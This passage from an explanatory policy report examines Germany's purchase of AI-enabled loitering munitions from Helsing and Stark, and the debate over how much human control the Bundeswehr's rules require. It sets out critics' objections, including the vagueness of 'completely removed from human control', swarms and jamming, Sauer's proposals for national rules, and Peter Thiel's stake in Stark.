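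So the wording makes it fairly clear that such an attack falls outside the ban, but not whether the Bundeswehr would allow it. The ministry wants human interaction whenever possible and more of it near civilians. A brigade defending Lithuania would fight on land, often close to villages and roads, so the reasons for less interaction at sea or in the air would seldom apply. But an officer could argue that heavy jamming made interaction impossible. The public concept does not specify whether the munition must then stop or may select a target without human input.

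Finally, suppose one approval releases ten munitions. If the operator has assigned each of them a particular tank, the official wording covers the attack, as it does in the case of the broken link. If the operator approves an attack on a tank column and the munitions divide the vehicles among themselves, people have set the limits while software chooses the individual targets. Helsing's promise that one person can control a swarm fits either arrangement. The German criteria do not specify how many weapons a person may release at once, or whether an approval must name each target.

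The government has had chances to clarify its position. In February 2025 it classified its answer to a question about plans to buy swarms of combat drones. In the enquiry it answered in April 2026, the AfD suggested that meaningful human control would no longer be possible with large swarms and asked whether insisting on it would weaken Germany's defences. The government replied that it saw no such danger and that the Bundeswehr always uses AI in accordance with the law and its rules of engagement, but it did not explain how a person would control a swarm.

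## What do the critics say, and what are the replies?

Critics made most of their arguments about autonomy before Germany had ordered any loitering munitions. After the large orders came, people argued mostly about money, investors and whether the weapons worked. The older criticism still matters because it concerned the wording the government later used to defend the purchases.

Some of the criticism predates the 2021 coalition agreement. On 1 November 2021, while the parties were still negotiating, researchers in AI and computer science appealed to the party leaders to stop the arming of drones and outlaw autonomous weapons. FIfF-Kommunikation's *Die Bewaffnung von Drohnen für die Bundeswehr stoppen* (2021) reprints the appeal. The coalition agreement, presented about three weeks later, rejected some autonomous weapons but allowed armed drones.

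### The word "completely"

The Left Party objected to the new wording in August 2022. In *Internationale Ächtung autonomer Waffensysteme*, Al-Dailami, Hunko and Nastić asked the government what "completely removed from human control" meant. They argued that "completely" left a lot of room for interpretation because nobody had settled how much autonomy a weapon needs to qualify. They also doubted that anyone could clearly separate fully autonomous weapons from the rest, because one component of a modern weapon can act autonomously while people control the others. If software picks the target but a crew decides when to launch, the weapon might never count as "completely" removed from human control.

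*Zur internationalen Ächtung autonomer Waffensysteme*, a second enquiry from April 2024 by Al-Dailami, Nastić and colleagues, says the government declined to comment on the coalition agreement because it was not an official government document. That is formally correct, since such agreements are signed by parties rather than governments. But the government had already adopted the same restriction in June 2022, when it told the Bundestag it was working to outlaw weapons "completely" removed from human control.

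By 2024 Al-Dailami and Nastić had left the Left Party for the BSW, Sahra Wagenknecht's new party. In their second enquiry, they said that whether a weapon is under any "framework of human control" is a philosophical question, not a technical one, and argued that such wording hinders a ban. They also asked whether a weapon would count as a LAWS if people could only start its mission and abort it with a "kill switch".

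The German government's May 2024 reply, *Zur internationalen Ächtung autonomer Waffensysteme*, refers to an earlier reply instead of answering that question. It adds that, as far as the government knows, no weapon that meets its definition exists.

If no such weapon existed in 2024, the rejection could not have stopped the Bundeswehr from buying anything then on the market, which supports the critics. A ban on weapons that nobody uses can still be worthwhile. In 1995, states banned blinding lasers under the CCW before such weapons had come into wide use. But that ban specifically covers lasers designed to blind people permanently, so a buyer can tell whether a weapon falls under it, while the German wording offers no comparable test.

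In the same reply, the government said it does not fund research projects that include a fully autonomous chain from recognising a target to attacking it. This is a more useful test. A munition that searches an area and attacks a tank without anyone's approval would probably fail it. Applying the test to purchases as well would answer much of the Left Party's objection, but the government stated it only for research funding.

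The wording has shaped even the demands of critics within the SPD. Jusos Bezirk Hannover's *Menschenwürde statt Maschinengewalt* (2025), a motion by young Social Democrats for a regional party conference, criticises the 2025 coalition agreement for promoting combat-capable unmanned systems without naming international regulation as a goal. The government has since restated that goal. The motion demands that the Bundeswehr buy no "fully autonomous" armed drones and does not mention Helsing or Stark. As the government uses the term, the SPD could adopt this demand without cancelling any of the orders.

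### Could someone remove the human approval?

The German Peace Society (DFG-VK) and the German section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) objected to loitering munitions themselves in November 2024, five months before the first German contracts. *Feministische Außenpolitik in der Praxis*, written for the two groups by Çetin and Menninger, notes that many loitering munitions still need a human to approve an attack, but that this step can be removed, which would turn them into autonomous weapons. It gives the Israeli Mini Harpy as an example of a munition already advertised with a fully autonomous mode.

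This matters for the HX-2 because its software can probably recognise targets after it has lost contact with the operator. Helsing's co-founder Gundbert Scherf rejects the charge, insisting in osna.fm's *Kamikaze Drone Maker Helsing Calls for Europe to Arm NATO's Eastern Flank* that the company builds no autonomous killing machines and that no machine decides for itself. That may well describe how Helsing wants armies to use the HX-2 today, but it leaves open whether a customer or a later software update could remove the need for the operator's approval.

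The Hannover motion argues that human approval may be of little value even if it remains required. Operators often cannot tell how the software arrived at its proposal. They tend to trust computers too much, and the amount and speed of the data can overwhelm them.

Çetin and Menninger describe how the Israeli army used a system called Lavender in Gaza to score residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported that officers had blanket permission to use the results for killing without checking them thoroughly. An operator who looks at a camera image of a tank has an easier task, because a tank is visible and membership of an armed group usually isn't. The case is more relevant to the German munitions if one person has to supervise a swarm.

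In November 2026 newspapers reported on the study on human control by the Bundestag's research service. *Bundestags-Gutachten sieht Bedenken bei Bundeswehr-Kamikazedrohnen* (2026) presented it as raising considerable questions of international law about the Bundeswehr's drones. Wiegold replied that the 23-page study deals with lethal autonomous weapons in general and that the Bundeswehr's munitions look comparatively unproblematic by its standards. This seems right as long as a person approves each target. The legal questions would be much more serious if the munitions chose targets themselves.

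### Should Germany have binding rules of its own?

If removing one step can make a weapon autonomous, the rules for using it matter more than its official class. Frank Sauer argued for such rules in about 2022, well before the orders, in *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen*. Sauer defines autonomy as handing the selection and engagement of targets over to a machine, and starts from the view that this is neither new nor wrong in itself. The Bundeswehr already does it with Patriot air-defence missiles and on its frigates, and Sauer thinks it should continue.

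Sauer complained that Germany had no up-to-date, binding strategy on autonomy in weapons, while the United States and France had official guidelines. Without rules, it might be unclear who is responsible for unlawful deaths. Leaving life-and-death decisions to algorithms would also violate human dignity, including that of enemy soldiers. Opposing systems could escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene, much as trading algorithms have caused sudden crashes on financial markets.

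Sauer defends national regulation with three theses:

1. Experts already agree on the concept. Instead of trying to define a separate class of autonomous weapons, regulators should ask whether a human or a machine does a given task, and when and where.
2. The form of the rules is clear. Germany should require effective human control over all of the Bundeswehr's weapons. It should give up weapons that cannot ensure such control, and weapons designed to target only people, for instance by their faces, body temperature or gait.
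3. Such rules bring no military disadvantage. Autonomous anti-personnel weapons are out of the question for the Bundeswehr anyway, and it could use all other systems against military targets as long as humans keep effective control.

The defence ministry's AI concept of 2026 answers part of this criticism. Germany now has an official document on the subject, and its account of human control overlaps with Sauer's. Both require that people understand how a weapon will behave and take responsibility for its effects. But Sauer had also warned that lists of criteria such as lethality and the ability to decide or learn do not work in regulatory practice, and the ministry uses such a list to define a LAWS.

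The biggest gap concerns loitering munitions. Sauer argues that people can keep effective control without stepping into every decision when a frigate automatically defends itself against hypersonic cruise missiles. But when infantry use loitering munitions in a town, Sauer argues, a human must select and engage the target, for ethical and legal reasons. The ministry's concept sets a weaker standard, calling for human interaction "whenever possible", and its public version contains no specific rule for loitering munitions.

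The ministry also began buying the munitions before the concept was in place. It signed its first contracts a year before the concept took effect, and the budget committee approved the first large orders about two months before. At the end of March 2026, the federal government was still telling the Bundestag that the concept would provide guidelines for weighing the risks of using AI against the risks of not using it. But Panzerbrigade 45 is due to get its munitions from 2027, so the ministry still has some time to write more specific rules.

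People who disagree about autonomy itself agree that Germany needs such rules. Çetin and Menninger, whose organisations oppose war, also demand a national guideline and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The AI expert Jutta Weber thinks ethical warfare with autonomous weapons is hardly possible and calls for clear limits, according to the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Expertin*. The young Social Democrats want a national moratorium on LAWS until international rules exist, but under the ministry's definition of LAWS, this would not stop any of the Bundeswehr's orders.

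Dahlmann (2023), of the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg, argued that regulators should determine which decisions people must make in which situations, and where machine support makes sense. For loitering munitions, that would mean specifying, for example, whether an operator must see the target before approving an attack and what happens if the link to the operator breaks. The ministry could do this without waiting for the Geneva talks. Sauer thinks Germany should regulate itself first so that it can argue more credibly for an international agreement.

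### Thiel's stake and other objections to the purchase

When the budget committee voted on 25 February 2026, the Greens and others objected to Peter Thiel's stake in Stark. Thiel is a US billionaire who co-founded the data company Palantir and has funded Republican politicians. Critics did not want the Bundeswehr to depend on a supplier he might influence. Stark replied that Thiel held less than 10 percent of the company and had no special voting rights.

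That is a fair answer to the fear that Thiel could direct what Stark builds or whom it supplies, but it does not address the objection that he should not profit from German defence spending at all. AFP's *German MPs approve military drones deal with start-ups Stark, Helsing* (2026) reports that the committee approved the deals despite the criticism. The committee capped Stark's contract, but it set the same cap for Helsing, so the cap was probably not a response to Thiel.

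Critics also worry that data or control over the software could end up abroad. When the AfD asked about training data from companies such as Helsing and Stark, the German government answered that the data is stored on servers in Germany or elsewhere in the EU. Asked whether the Bundeswehr requires such companies to disclose their source code, the government replied only that contracts include provisions for key technologies.

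Ownership seems to have received more attention than autonomy in February, but neither dominated. The budget committee meets behind closed doors, so the evidence comes mostly from press reports, which focus on the price, the cap and the failed trials. Shortly before the vote, Pflüger (2026), who writes for the antimilitarist Informationsstelle Militarisierung (IMI), complained that the public was discussing whether the drones worked, with hardly any political debate about an "Epochenbruch", an epochal break in weaponry. Pflüger opposes the purchase, but the committee's reported conditions support the complaint, since none of them limits autonomy. The AfD's enquiry raised the issue of autonomy, but the government answered it five weeks after the vote.

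Another IMI author, Marischka, had criticised the ministry in 2025 for deciding on the first contracts without parliament while the parties were still negotiating a coalition. Marischka quotes General Breuer's justification that the threat required "maximum acceleration". These trial contracts were presumably too small to need the budget committee's approval. The much larger orders of 2026 did go to parliament, so the objection applies only to the trials.

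Aktion Freiheit statt Angst's *Why does my rambling from yesterday bother me?* (2026) objects that loitering munitions are purely offensive weapons, although the German constitution allows the Bundeswehr to fight only in defence. But a defending army also has to destroy tanks and artillery, often at long range. If this argument ruled out the HX-2, it would rule out most of the Bundeswehr's missiles too.

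None of these objections depends on artificial intelligence. Critics could have raised all three if the ministry had bought ordinary howitzers from a company with the same investor during the same coalition talks.

### Would limits on autonomy handicap the Bundeswehr?

Other critics worry that Germany restricts itself too much. The CDU and CSU raised this concern in their January 2025 question about Russia, but the federal government did not address the possible disadvantage in its reply.

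In 2026 the AfD described a paradox in which ethics require human control but combat requires the speed of an algorithm. It argued that Germany's focus on ethics, together with slow bureaucracy and a lack of research and data, would become a serious problem. The government rejected both this assessment and the AfD's concern about drone swarms. It added that its risk management also considers the risks of not using AI.

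The government could have given the stronger reply that rejecting this class of weapons took nothing away from the Bundeswehr, since it had told the Bundestag in 2024 that no such weapons existed. But it would then have conceded much of the Left Party's point that the rejection is too narrow. Only a stricter rule, such as requiring a person to choose every target, could be a real handicap.

Even that rule would rarely cause much delay. An HX-2 needs more than ten minutes to fly 50 kilometres, so taking ten seconds to approve a strike would make little difference. Seconds do matter in defence against incoming missiles, but Sauer would allow automatic fire there, as the ministry does.

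Human control is also not the main obstacle to using more AI. In *Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz*, a paper from the CDU-affiliated Konrad Adenauer Foundation, Zowislo-Grünewald, Beitzinger and colleagues (2026) see considerable gaps in the Bundeswehr's capabilities on the digital battlefield and argue that it must use AI actively to deter an enemy. Their main remedies are a change of mindset, different planning and procurement, and digital sovereignty, all of which are compatible with a human approving each strike.

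A strict rule does put the brigade at a disadvantage when jamming cuts the link before the operator has chosen a target. The munition would have to abort its attack, while a Russian one without such limits could keep searching. If this happened to half of all launches, the brigade would need twice as many munitions for the same number of attacks. At roughly 63,000 euros per HX-2, the extra munitions would be expensive but not crippling, unless the brigade ran out.

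A munition that searches for targets on its own also has disadvantages, since it may attack a decoy or a friendly vehicle. Sauer pointed out that reflective tape on a stop sign could fool self-driving cars in 2022, and argued that soldiers might want to keep a human involved for their own safety. Recognition software has improved a lot since then, so this argument is probably weaker now. Commanders would also have a strong reason to let munitions search on their own in a war with heavy jamming.
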